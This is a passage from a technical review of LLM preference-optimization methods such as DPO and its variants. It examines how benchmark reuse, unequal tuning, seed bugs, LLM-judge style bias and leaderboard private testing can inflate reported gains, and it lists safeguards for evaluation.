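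Setting $2\binom{T-1}{j-1}\exp(-2n\varepsilon_j^2)$ equal to $\delta/K$ and solving gives

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\!\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\binom{T-1}{j-1}\right)}.$$

With 50 queries and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories for the last model, but only their logarithm matters. At 95% confidence the margins are:

| Validation items | First model | Seventh improvement |
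|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
| 805 | ±5.9 points | ±11.7 points |

Reducing the last margin to 2 points would take about 27,600 prompts. A sharper inequality gives tighter margins when scores are far from 50%. For a measured win rate of 20% on 805 prompts, it bounds the true rate between about 12% and 30%. In the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well inside the guaranteed margins.

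Like the earlier guarantees, this bound doesn't cover the length-controlled win rate. It also doesn't cover the reward model's loss, because that loss can exceed 1. The most relevant of the eight tasks therefore has experimental support but no theorem. The bound applies to each model's score, not its lead over the previous best. Sun and colleagues test those leads by counting possible histories in a similar way.

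### Small differences on 805 prompts

An 11.7-point margin rules out severe overfitting, but preference optimization researchers usually need to detect much smaller differences. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) puts the effect of changing the loss function at about one percentage point.

Suppose a researcher tries 50 equally good configurations on AlpacaEval 2 and checks only whether each one sets a new best score. On average 4.5 of them will, counting the first, although nothing has improved. The final score will be 1.8 points too high if the configurations' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 4.0 points too high if they are independent. Both errors are far below the limit set by the guarantee, but larger than the effect of a typical new loss. One-bit feedback worked for the agents on validation sets of at least 5,000 items, where chance produces smaller differences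 between scores. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so many of the new bests could be noise.

The reproduction test wouldn't detect this inflation either. A learning rate, β and γ fit into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent that trained with the same configuration would reproduce any inflation that came from those settings happening to suit those prompts. Even if all the inflation disappeared, a 1.8-point drop from a 40% win rate would be within the 5% tolerance.

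## Do DPO variants still beat DPO when rerun under equal conditions?

A published lead over DPO can come from a better loss function, a lucky hyperparameter search or a poorly tuned DPO baseline. Researchers with no method of their own to promote can tell these apart by retraining every method on the same data, with the same code and the same search effort. If a variant still leads, its advantage doesn't depend on its inventors' choices.

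Unequal tuning effort is easy to find. *AlphaPO* (2025), which introduces a variant of SimPO, took DPO's β and learning rate from SimPO's code repository. For its own method, it started from SimPO's best settings and then searched further, one hyperparameter at a time.

A variant's lead over DPO can disappear in a rerun because the original score was lucky, the original baseline was weak, or the rerun used settings that don't suit the variant. In the last case, the original claim could still be right. Most of the disagreement about the results below is over whether the rerun settings were suitable.

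### Twenty losses on school mathematics

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model with DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times with different random seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Li scored the trained models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which have fixed answers and so need no judge.

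With 19 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one false finding. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so a variant counted as different from DPO only if its p-value was below 0.0026.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
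| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven variants scored higher than DPO, with ORPO furthest ahead, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored lower than DPO. Li concluded that the loss function is the wrong thing to work on, since changing it shifts scores by about one point, while changing model size shifts them by about 50.

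There is a precedent in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. As with DPO, researchers published many variants of its loss function. Li cites a 2018 study by Mario Lucic and colleagues, which found that most variants did not outperform the original GAN under controlled evaluation.

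### What five runs can detect

Li's test could hardly have found a winner of realistic size. If a variant's scores vary as much between runs as DPO's do, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. With so few runs, the corrected test requires a lead of about 4.3 standard errors:

$$4.31 \times 2.27 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}.$$

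That is the smallest observed lead that would pass. A variant would need a true lead of about 7.8 points to have an 80% chance of passing, and one that was truly one point better would pass less than 1% of the time. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a one-point difference, but given the spreads in the table, that would take roughly 150 runs of each method. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours to train, so 150 runs of all 20 methods would take about 900 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a model this small.

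The lack of a significant winner doesn't mean the methods perform equally well. ORPO leads DPO by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.9 without the correction and about −2 to +10 with it. ORPO could therefore be slightly worse than DPO or far better. Selection bias also tends to inflate the lead, because ORPO is the best of 19. If all the methods were equally good, random variation between runs would still put the best variant about 1.9 points above DPO on average. ORPO's true lead in this setup is probably positive but smaller than 4.1 points.

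Comparing all the methods together is more informative than running 19 separate tests. Excluding SimPO and AlphaPO, which did much worse than the rest, leaves 18 methods. If these were equally good, their five-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The actual figure is 2.4, far more than chance variation between runs would produce. Taken at face value, Li's own data show that the losses differ, typically by a couple of points, though five runs are too few to tell which ones beat DPO.

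### The seed fault

The data may be misleading, though, because Li found a bug in the training code after the main experiments. The data shuffler always used seed 0, regardless of the seed assigned to the run, so runs of the same method saw the same examples in the same order. In the main comparison of eight algorithms, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

The fault affected supervised fine-tuning and the methods that train on fixed preference pairs, at every model size. Reinforcement learning runs, in which the model generates new answers during training, still varied. Li fixed the code and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.08, and SimPO's fell from 43.44 to 38.67. The ranking of the five methods did not change. Li also repeated a few runs at 3 billion parameters, but none at 7 billion and none with ORPO.

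The fault's effect on the 20-method comparison is less clear. Twelve of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses in all five runs, which Li attributes to the same fault. Yet every method's accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, and Li doesn't explain how identical training could lead to different scores. If the data order was fixed, the five runs understate how much a score would change under another order. A method that happened to suit that order would then look better than it is, so the fault weakens the evidence both for and against real differences between the methods.

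The retrained models provide cleaner evidence. IPO's three runs scored between 52.0 and 52.5, and DPO's between 48.2 and 49.6. The gap of 3.2 points has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01. Three runs per method is very few, but this is some evidence that IPO really was better than DPO with these settings.

### One setting for every method

Li didn't tune the variants separately. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but the listed configurations give DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO the same learning rate and the same β of 0.1. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings change with model size and dataset, so a shared configuration will suit some methods better than others.

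It suits SimPO especially badly. SimPO's β multiplies an average log-probability per token, whereas DPO's β multiplies a log-ratio for the whole answer, so the two values aren't comparable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses β values from 2 to 10 for SimPO, roughly following the original paper. Li used β = 0.1 with a margin γ of 0.5. To meet that margin, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β = 5, which means its tokens must be about 150 times as probable on (geometric) average. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.25, one of the pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they need to be only 1.6 times as probable.

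Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen 2.5 models. The best β was 20, the highest they tried and 200 times Li's value. SimPO still trailed DPO on GSM8K, by 4.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 14 billion. SimPO may therefore be weaker than DPO at this task, but much of the 11.5-point deficit Li found was probably due to Li's settings.

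More seeds wouldn't have fixed this. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds across its full search, and that extra seeds cannot make up for a poorly explored search space. In its continuous-control experiments, the ranking of algorithms kept changing as the tuning budget grew, even after the best scores had begun to level off.

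The experiment shows that someone who replaces DPO's loss without changing the settings shouldn't expect a dependable gain. Li also argues that separate tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion because no variant won. That doesn't follow, because the test requires a 6-point lead and the settings may have lowered some variants' scores.

### SimPO's win at 7 billion parameters

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO moved from last place to first, scoring 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO, 81.4% for IPO and 80.2% for KTO. Li attributes the reversal to model size. Li trained these models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but LoRA and full training gave similar results in a check at 3 billion parameters.

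The reversal is weak evidence that SimPO is better for larger models. Because of the seed fault, each 7-billion-parameter score effectively comes from one training run, and the standard error from 1,319 problems alone is about one point. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The scores above count an answer only if it follows the expected format, but under a more flexible extraction rule, DPO comes first with 85.0% and SimPO last of the four with 81.0%.

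The differences on GSM8K also did not carry over to other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods, including supervised fine-tuning and one reinforcement learning method, were spread across 19.3 points on GSM8K but were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, where SimPO came second. None of these tests resembles a chat benchmark.

### Equal grids for 17 algorithms

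*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate hyperparameter search for each of 17 algorithms. The researchers chose three hyperparameters for each algorithm and tried three values of each, which gave 27 configurations per algorithm on each task. They consulted the methods' inventors about the ranges. The project took more than 3,500 training runs of Gemma models with 2 billion parameters.

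One task was summarizing Reddit posts and the other was producing helpful and harmless replies in conversation. Spangher and colleagues first filtered the runs by reward and, as one of their measures, by word overlap with reference summaries. They then compared the selected models with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates according to the larger of their two judges:

| Method | Summaries | Conversation |
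|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO (a general form that includes DPO and IPO) | 64% | 49% |
| DRO (learns from single rated answers) | 61% | 58% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

None of these alternatives beat DPO on either task, though IPO tied with it on summaries. With 200 prompts, each win rate near 69% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the comparison can't detect small differences. But IPO's 18-point deficit in conversation is too large to attribute to prompt sampling. The judge was only about 70% accurate. Random mistakes would mostly make the methods look more alike, but a consistent bias toward some style of answer could change the ranking.

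Lucas Spangher also co-wrote the paper that introduced DRO, so the team had some stake in the results. But DRO finished below DPO on both tasks, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking.

This comparison also tested a version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, whereas the DPO baseline in the SimPO paper learned from a fixed dataset. The new preferences may have improved DPO's scores. But in all three of its setups, DPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so a wider search might have raised its scores further. The comparison did not include SimPO or ORPO.

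### Reruns on chat benchmarks

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a setup much closer to the usual one. They trained Llama and Mistral models on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, tuned eight methods, and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

Their results include a close relative of SimPO's largest published win. Meng and colleagues had used Llama-3-8B, and the rerun used its successor, Llama 3.1 8B:

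| Arena-Hard win rate | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama-3-Base | 15.9 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Rerun, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 21.5 | 2.5 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank by two-thirds, or 5 points, and the 95% intervals in the rerun overlap. DPO scored 3.1 points higher than in the original comparison, and SimPO scored 1.9 points lower. The models aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weak baseline contributed more to the original lead than an inflated SimPO score did. DPO's best β in the rerun was 0.003. Like the best value in the Pre-DPO study, it was lower than any the SimPO team had tried.

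The rerun conditions weren't perfectly equal either. For this Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 18 configurations of DPO but only seven of SimPO, all seven with one learning rate that they considered suitable based on earlier work. They also seem to have chosen settings by AlpacaEval 2 score, which makes the Arena-Hard results more reliable evidence.

Their summary that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO" is slightly too strong. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO and ORPO both scored above DPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score and IPO had the best length-controlled win rate. These leads may be noise, and the variant that came first changed with the model and benchmark, as one would expect if the best few methods are nearly equal.

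Equal tuning did reveal one consistent difference. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose losses depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The other four are pointwise methods, which raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. There are 70 possible sets of four methods that could take the top four places, so if the grouping made no difference, the chance of the pairwise methods taking them all would be 1 in 70, or 0.014. That figure would be too low if the researchers had noticed the grouping only after seeing the scores. But the same split appeared with Mistral 7B, although results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were mixed.

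The result of a rerun can depend heavily on the training recipe. ORPO normally combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. In one experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it that way and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8, against 23.4 for DPO. When they did the fine-tuning first and then used only the preference part of ORPO's loss, its win rate rose to 24.1. This modified version matches DPO, but it is arguably a different method.

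*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a smaller comparison of SimPO and DPO by researchers who were studying training data and had no reason to favour either loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SimPO on the data they had used for DPO, trying four pairs of β and γ and two dataset sizes. SimPO improved on the SFT model by 5.2 points on an average of 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, but DPO scored about one point higher than SimPO.

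These chat comparisons all reuse public benchmark prompts, so they can expose a weak baseline but can't remove an advantage a method gained from earlier selection on those prompts. The choice of judge can matter even more than the training. When *LSC-DPO* rescored the SimPO team's released Llama-3-Base models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1, every preference-trained model it tested scored below the SFT model.

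## Alignment gains on new prompts, new judges and new voters

When the *LSC-DPO* team rescored SimPO's models, they changed the judge and kept the prompts. A direct test of adaptive overfitting would do the opposite and re-collect the prompts, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Alignment research has only looser substitutes for such a test, and they differ in what they change:

| Comparison | Prompts | Judge | Compared with |
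|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's models on Arena-Hard v0.1, rescored | Same | Newer model | Same reference model |
| SimPO's models on Arena-Hard v2.0 | New, harder | Newer model | Stronger reference model |
| Arena-Hard with questions from Reddit | New, of another kind | Same | Same reference model |
| SimPO's Gemma model on Chatbot Arena | New, written by voters | People | Other chatbots |

### SimPO's models under a newer judge

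OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged Arena-Hard in the SimPO paper. *LSC-DPO* therefore used GPT-4.1 to rescore the models that the SimPO team released for the Llama-3-Base setup. It scored them on the original 500 prompts and on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, whose reference model is o3-mini.

| Model | v0.1, original judge | v0.1, GPT-4.1 | v2.0, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
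| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 5.8 or 11.6 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 or 10.3 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

CPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference model and adds an SFT loss. CPO and SLiC-HF each have two original scores because two tables in the SimPO paper list different values.

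The SFT model's score rose from 3.3 to 26.4, which is hard to believe because every other score except CPO's moved by less than 5 points. If the new scores are right, every method made the SFT model worse.

The *LSC-DPO* team suggests that results from the new judging setups may not be comparable with the old ones. For the change of judge alone to explain the SFT model's jump, GPT-4.1 would have to give it eight times the win rate that GPT-4 Turbo did, while leaving DPO's score almost unchanged. A new preference for longer or shorter answers can't explain the jump, because in the original runs the SFT model wrote the shortest Arena-Hard answers and CPO, the other model whose score jumped, wrote the longest.

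A wrong chat template (the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins) would normally lower a score. It could explain the rise only if the original 3.3 was wrong, and other evidence suggests it wasn't. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 4.4 in one table and 9.2 in another for a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on the same UltraChat data. The *LSC-DPO* team's own SFT model, trained with SimPO's recipe, reached only 6.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2 for DPO.

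That leaves a mix-up of models or answers as the most likely explanation. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard with the original judge, and the CPO model trained from it scored 28.8. If these two were mistakenly used in place of the Base models, both jumps would be much less surprising. This is a guess, but anyone with the saved answers could check it. Until someone does, the rescoring is poor evidence that preference optimization made the starting model worse.

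The results for the other seven models are more believable. Their rankings under the two judges have a correlation of 0.82, and SimPO comes first under both, but its lead over DPO falls from 7.5 points to 3.8. Both judges rated answers to the same prompts, so any advantage from lucky prompts would mostly remain after the change of judge. About half of the lead therefore depended on how GPT-4 Turbo in particular rated the answers.

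On v2.0, DPO scores slightly higher than SimPO, although their intervals overlap. All the scores are close to zero because these models rarely beat o3-mini, so small differences in points can still matter, and it helps to compare odds. Under GPT-4.1 on the old prompts, SimPO's odds of winning were 1.29 times DPO's. If that ratio had held on v2.0, SimPO would have scored about 3.0% instead of 1.8% (± 0.4 points). The rest of SimPO's lead therefore doesn't seem to have carried over to the new prompts. Selection on the old prompts could be the cause, but the new prompts are also harder and have different reference answers.

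The *LSC-DPO* team left Arena-Hard out of their main results and disclosed these scores in an appendix. Dropping a benchmark after seeing scores on it can hide a failure, but the disclosed scores belong to other researchers' models, and readers can judge the decision. The stated reason, that Arena-Hard's judge was retired, is less convincing. AlpacaEval 2's official judge is the same version of GPT-4 Turbo, so it should have the same problem unless the team scored its models before the retirement.

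In the team's own training runs with Llama-3-8B, SimPO led DPO by 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, compared with 3.8 in the original paper. With Qwen3-8B, SimPO trailed by 0.4. The 805 prompts were the same, so the smaller lead with Llama-3-8B must come from differences in training, tuning or judging.

### Judges that reward style

Feuer and colleagues tested whether the gains from preference optimization appear on tests with known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 test items. They then compared three SFT models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in each score, in points, with each model named after its SFT data.

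| SFT model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

DPO raised Arena-Hard scores and lowered world knowledge scores every time. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for each score. Only the Magpie model had a large gain on any test with known answers, and its Arena-Hard gain was more than four times as large.

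Feuer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO, all starting from the UltraChat model. Choosing a method by its Arena-Hard score would have selected IPO, which scored highest of the five (15.7) but lowest on world knowledge and instruction following. ORPO scored highest on both of those but came fourth on Arena-Hard with 11.5. The rank correlation between Arena-Hard and each of the other two measures is −0.9, though with only five methods this could be a coincidence.

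Feuer and colleagues altered their best model's answers and scored them again to find out what the judge, GPT-4o mini, was rewarding. Its instructions were to consider correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
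| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized the model far less for including a false statement in every answer than for using a sarcastic tone. Some of these penalties are defensible, since heavy compression can remove useful detail and few people want an obnoxious assistant. The penalty for false statements, only 13%, is harder to defend because the judge had instructions to check the facts.

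In a separate test with four judges, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. But each judge rated all the criteria in the same reply, so its overall verdict may have influenced its style score. The altered answers are stronger evidence because only the answers changed.

These results fit judge exploitation better than adaptive overfitting, and fresh prompts wouldn't remove the problem. Feuer and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered questions with questions from popular non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If luck with the original 500 prompts had determined the ranking, new prompts should have changed it a lot. The test can't rule out that scores were inflated by one or two points, however,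 because inflation that small could easily leave a ranking of very different models unchanged.

Tests with known answers could miss a real gain, because preference training mostly teaches a model how to answer and adds few facts. A model could become clearer and more useful without knowing more, so users might see an improvement even when tests show no gain in world knowledge. Without that gain, though, a higher Arena-Hard score can't support a claim about accuracy.

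### A harder test for reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that researchers could easily mistake for a re-collected test set. Developers often use reward models to rank answers when they build preference pairs. The original *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people, and Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

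The task changed along with the prompts, so a 20-point drop on the new prompts may not reflect severe overfitting to the old ones. The new benchmark has 1,865 cases in six groups, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses it to test LLM judges. In five of the groups, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

The new format alone could produce most of the drop. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers but a higher average for right ones. A model that picks the right answer out of two 90% of the time will then pick it out of four 78% of the time. One that gets 80% with two answers will get 61% with four. That is a loss of 12 to 19 points with no overfitting and no change in prompt difficulty. Malik and colleagues also set out to make the data more challenging, which could easily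 account for the rest. Isolating overfitting would require scoring the new prompts in pairs, or the old ones in groups of four.

Malik and colleagues removed a less obvious form of reuse from RewardBench 2 by not taking prompts from benchmarks that are later used to test trained models. The Chat section of the original RewardBench includes prompts from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. A researcher might pick a reward model by its RewardBench score, use it to rank preference pairs, and test a model trained on those pairs on AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval prompts would then have influenced the training data, even if the researcher never tuned on AlpacaEval 2. The effect is probably small, because those prompts only helped to choose among a limited number of reward models.

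### SimPO with human voters

Testing on Chatbot Arena changes both the prompts and the judge. In September 2024, Meng and colleagues reported that they had trained Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model with SimPO and submitted the result to the Arena leaderboard. The original model ranked 36th and the SimPO version 25th, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that part of the gain was real. The team had relied only on automated scores during development, so the votes did not affect which version they submitted. But the test compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO. The team also trained a DPO version of the Gemma model, which scored 67.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.9 on Arena-Hard, against 72.4 and 59.1 for SimPO. They reported votes only for the SimPO version, and the DPO version might have risen just as far.

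Meng and colleagues give ranks but no Arena scores, so any estimate of how much of the gain carried over is rough. The model's score rose from 51.1 to 72.4 on AlpacaEval 2, which corresponds to about 160 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale, and from 40.8 to 59.1 on Arena-Hard, which corresponds to about 129. The spacing between leaderboard places can be estimated from the test submissions in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, where two models 17 points apart had four others between them and two models 38 points apart had nine. At that spacing, eleven places would be about 40 points, or a quarter to a third of the gain predicted by the automated benchmarks.

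The spacing comes from 2025 and may have been wider in 2024, when the leaderboard had fewer models. Even if the estimate is right, the shortfall may have causes other than overfitting. Many voters ask easy questions that both models answer well, and careless votes pull every comparison towards 50%.

Human voters also respond to style. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, introduced an alternative ranking that adjusts for answer length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO version of Gemma wrote answers about 17% longer than the original model's, so length may have helped it with voters too. But votes seem to depend somewhat more on substance than LLM judges' verdicts do. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between Chatbot Arena scores and HELM, a collection of tests mostly with known answers, compared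 with 0.40 for Arena-Hard. Both figures are imprecise because the sample is so small.

### The dispute over private testing

Selection bias can also affect votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the private testing mentioned earlier, using a family of models with an average score of 1200, and calculates the expected score of the best one. With 20 versions, the best scored about 50 points above the average, but the paper's summary of the same simulation puts the gain at about 100 points with 10 versions.

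LMArena, which now operates the leaderboard, disputed both the size and the meaning of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. In an accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It also accused them of confusing selection bias, which is the part of the gain due to chance, with real improvement. A developer who tests 20 versions may find one that is really better, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

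LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the top score among 50 equally good models would be too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. The bias is larger with fewer votes. Test models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* had intervals of roughly ±20 points, which means a standard error of about 10 points. If Meta's 27 private versions had received similar numbers of votes, the top score among them would have been up to 20 points too high.

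For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above the average, as in the simulation, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If chance contributes a standard error of 10 points, then only about 7 of the 50 points are selection bias, by the formula from Hu and Tang given earlier. The other 43 come from finding a version that voters really prefer.

LMArena is therefore right that selection bias is small, but the larger part of the gain still matters for a fair comparison. A developer who tests 20 versions has an advantage over one who submits a single model, just as a heavily tuned method has an advantage over an untuned baseline. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a real test in which two final candidates for one Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not all chance, which suggests that versions can differ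 noticeably.

The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that anyone could submit versions if it had capacity. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public response didn't address the main problem, that companies could test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

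Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, a safeguard that AlpacaEval 2 lacks. If the published score pools old and new votes, an initial bias of 11 points falls to 5.5 once the number of votes has doubled, and to about 2 once it has grown fivefold. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. If the earlier votes also numbered 2,000, the fresh votes would halve the bias in the pooled score. Counting only the fresh votes would remove all of it.

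### The range of inflation

Of these comparisons, only the Chatbot Arena calculations isolate selection bias. They put the bias from very heavy private testing at 11 to 20 rating points, which would raise the selected model's expected win rate against an equal model from 50% to between 51.6% and 52.9%. That gain of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points is close to the 0.9 to 1.7 estimated earlier for tuning 30 configurations on AlpacaEval 2. One to three percentage points is therefore a reasonable range for the bias from a single extensive search, though neither estimate comes from testing chat models on a re-collected benchmark.

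The total overstatement can be much larger when it includes the effects of the judge's preferences and the type of prompt. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard halved with a newer judge and seems to have disappeared on newer prompts. The Gemma result is more encouraging, but it is a gain over the starting model, which is much larger than the difference between two loss functions.

None of these studies rebuilt AlpacaEval 2 by its original procedure. When Allouah and Duchi summarized the evidence on ordinary benchmark reuse in September 2026, their examples were still image classifiers and Kaggle competitions. AlpacaEval 2 drew its questions from five existing datasets, so someone could probably sample new ones from the same sources and keep the reference model. The judge's retirement is a bigger obstacle, because a new judge would have to score both the old and the new prompts.

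A single new set of 805 prompts would also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the errors of SimPO and DPO have a correlation of 0.8, the change in SimPO's lead from the old set to the new one would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop from 6.4 points to 4 would be only 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. Testing dozens of published models on the new prompts, as Recht and colleagues did with image classifiers, would give a much clearer answer than retesting one pair.

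## Safeguards for alignment evaluation

Rebuilding AlpacaEval 2 would help to check past gains, but a group writing a new paper can prevent most of the inflation. Each safeguard removes only some causes, and a few need far more than 805 prompts to be useful.

| Safeguard | Protects against | Main cost | With a few hundred prompts and an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and unseen sets | Selection bias, tuning to one benchmark's format | One more evaluation | Works |
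| Private or newly written prompts | Contamination | Writing or hosting the prompts | Works |
| A single final test | Selection bias | No second try | Works, but detects only gains of about 5 points |
| Decision-only feedback | Selection bias over many tests | A script that hides the scores | Detects only large gains |
| Equal searches, with every result published | Unequal tuning | More training for the baseline | Works |
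| Several seeds | Lucky training runs | More training | Works |
| Paired intervals and corrected tests | Chance differences | Almost none | Works, but the intervals are wide |
| Preregistration | Undisclosed choices | A little time | Works if nobody has scored the prompts yet |
| A fixed open-weight judge | Judges that change or disappear | Computing time | Works, but its biases remain |

### Separate development and unseen suites

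The developers of Tulu 3, a public recipe for turning Llama base models into chat assistants, separated tuning from testing on a large scale. As *Tulu 3* (2024) describes, they made decisions with a development suite that included AlpacaEval 2 and kept an unseen suite for finished models. Afterwards they also scored earlier checkpoints on the unseen suite, to see which decisions had carried over. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO changed the scores as follows:

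| Skill | Development benchmark: SFT → DPO | Unseen benchmark: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: 65.9 → 68.7 | GPQA: 31.9 → 31.2 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard: 67.9 → 65.8 | AGIEval: 56.2 → 61.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH: 31.5 → 42.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 → 33.0 |
| Coding | HumanEval: 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench: 11.5 → 9.5 |
| Following instructions | IFEval: 72.8 → 81.1 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 → 23.9 |
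| Average | 64.9 → 68.3 | 29.9 → 31.9 |

DPO helped on average in both suites, but the gain in mathematics almost vanished on the unseen benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, gaining 8.6 points on MATH and losing 0.3 on DeepMind Mathematics. The team suspects that formatting was the main cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models kept writing LaTeX where the unseen benchmark didn't call for it. This often interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted their answers.

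IFEval had a similar problem. It tests 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, and the team wrote IFEval-OOD with 52 new kinds. Including persona data in SFT improved the score only on the original kinds. Without it, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0.

Neither result is adaptive overfitting as defined earlier. A 10-point gain on a benchmark as large as MATH can't be luck, and fresh prompts with the same 25 kinds of instruction would probably have confirmed the IFEval gain. The unseen suite exposed both problems because it changed the kind of question as well as the questions. However, a lower score on an unseen suite isn't enough to identify the cause.

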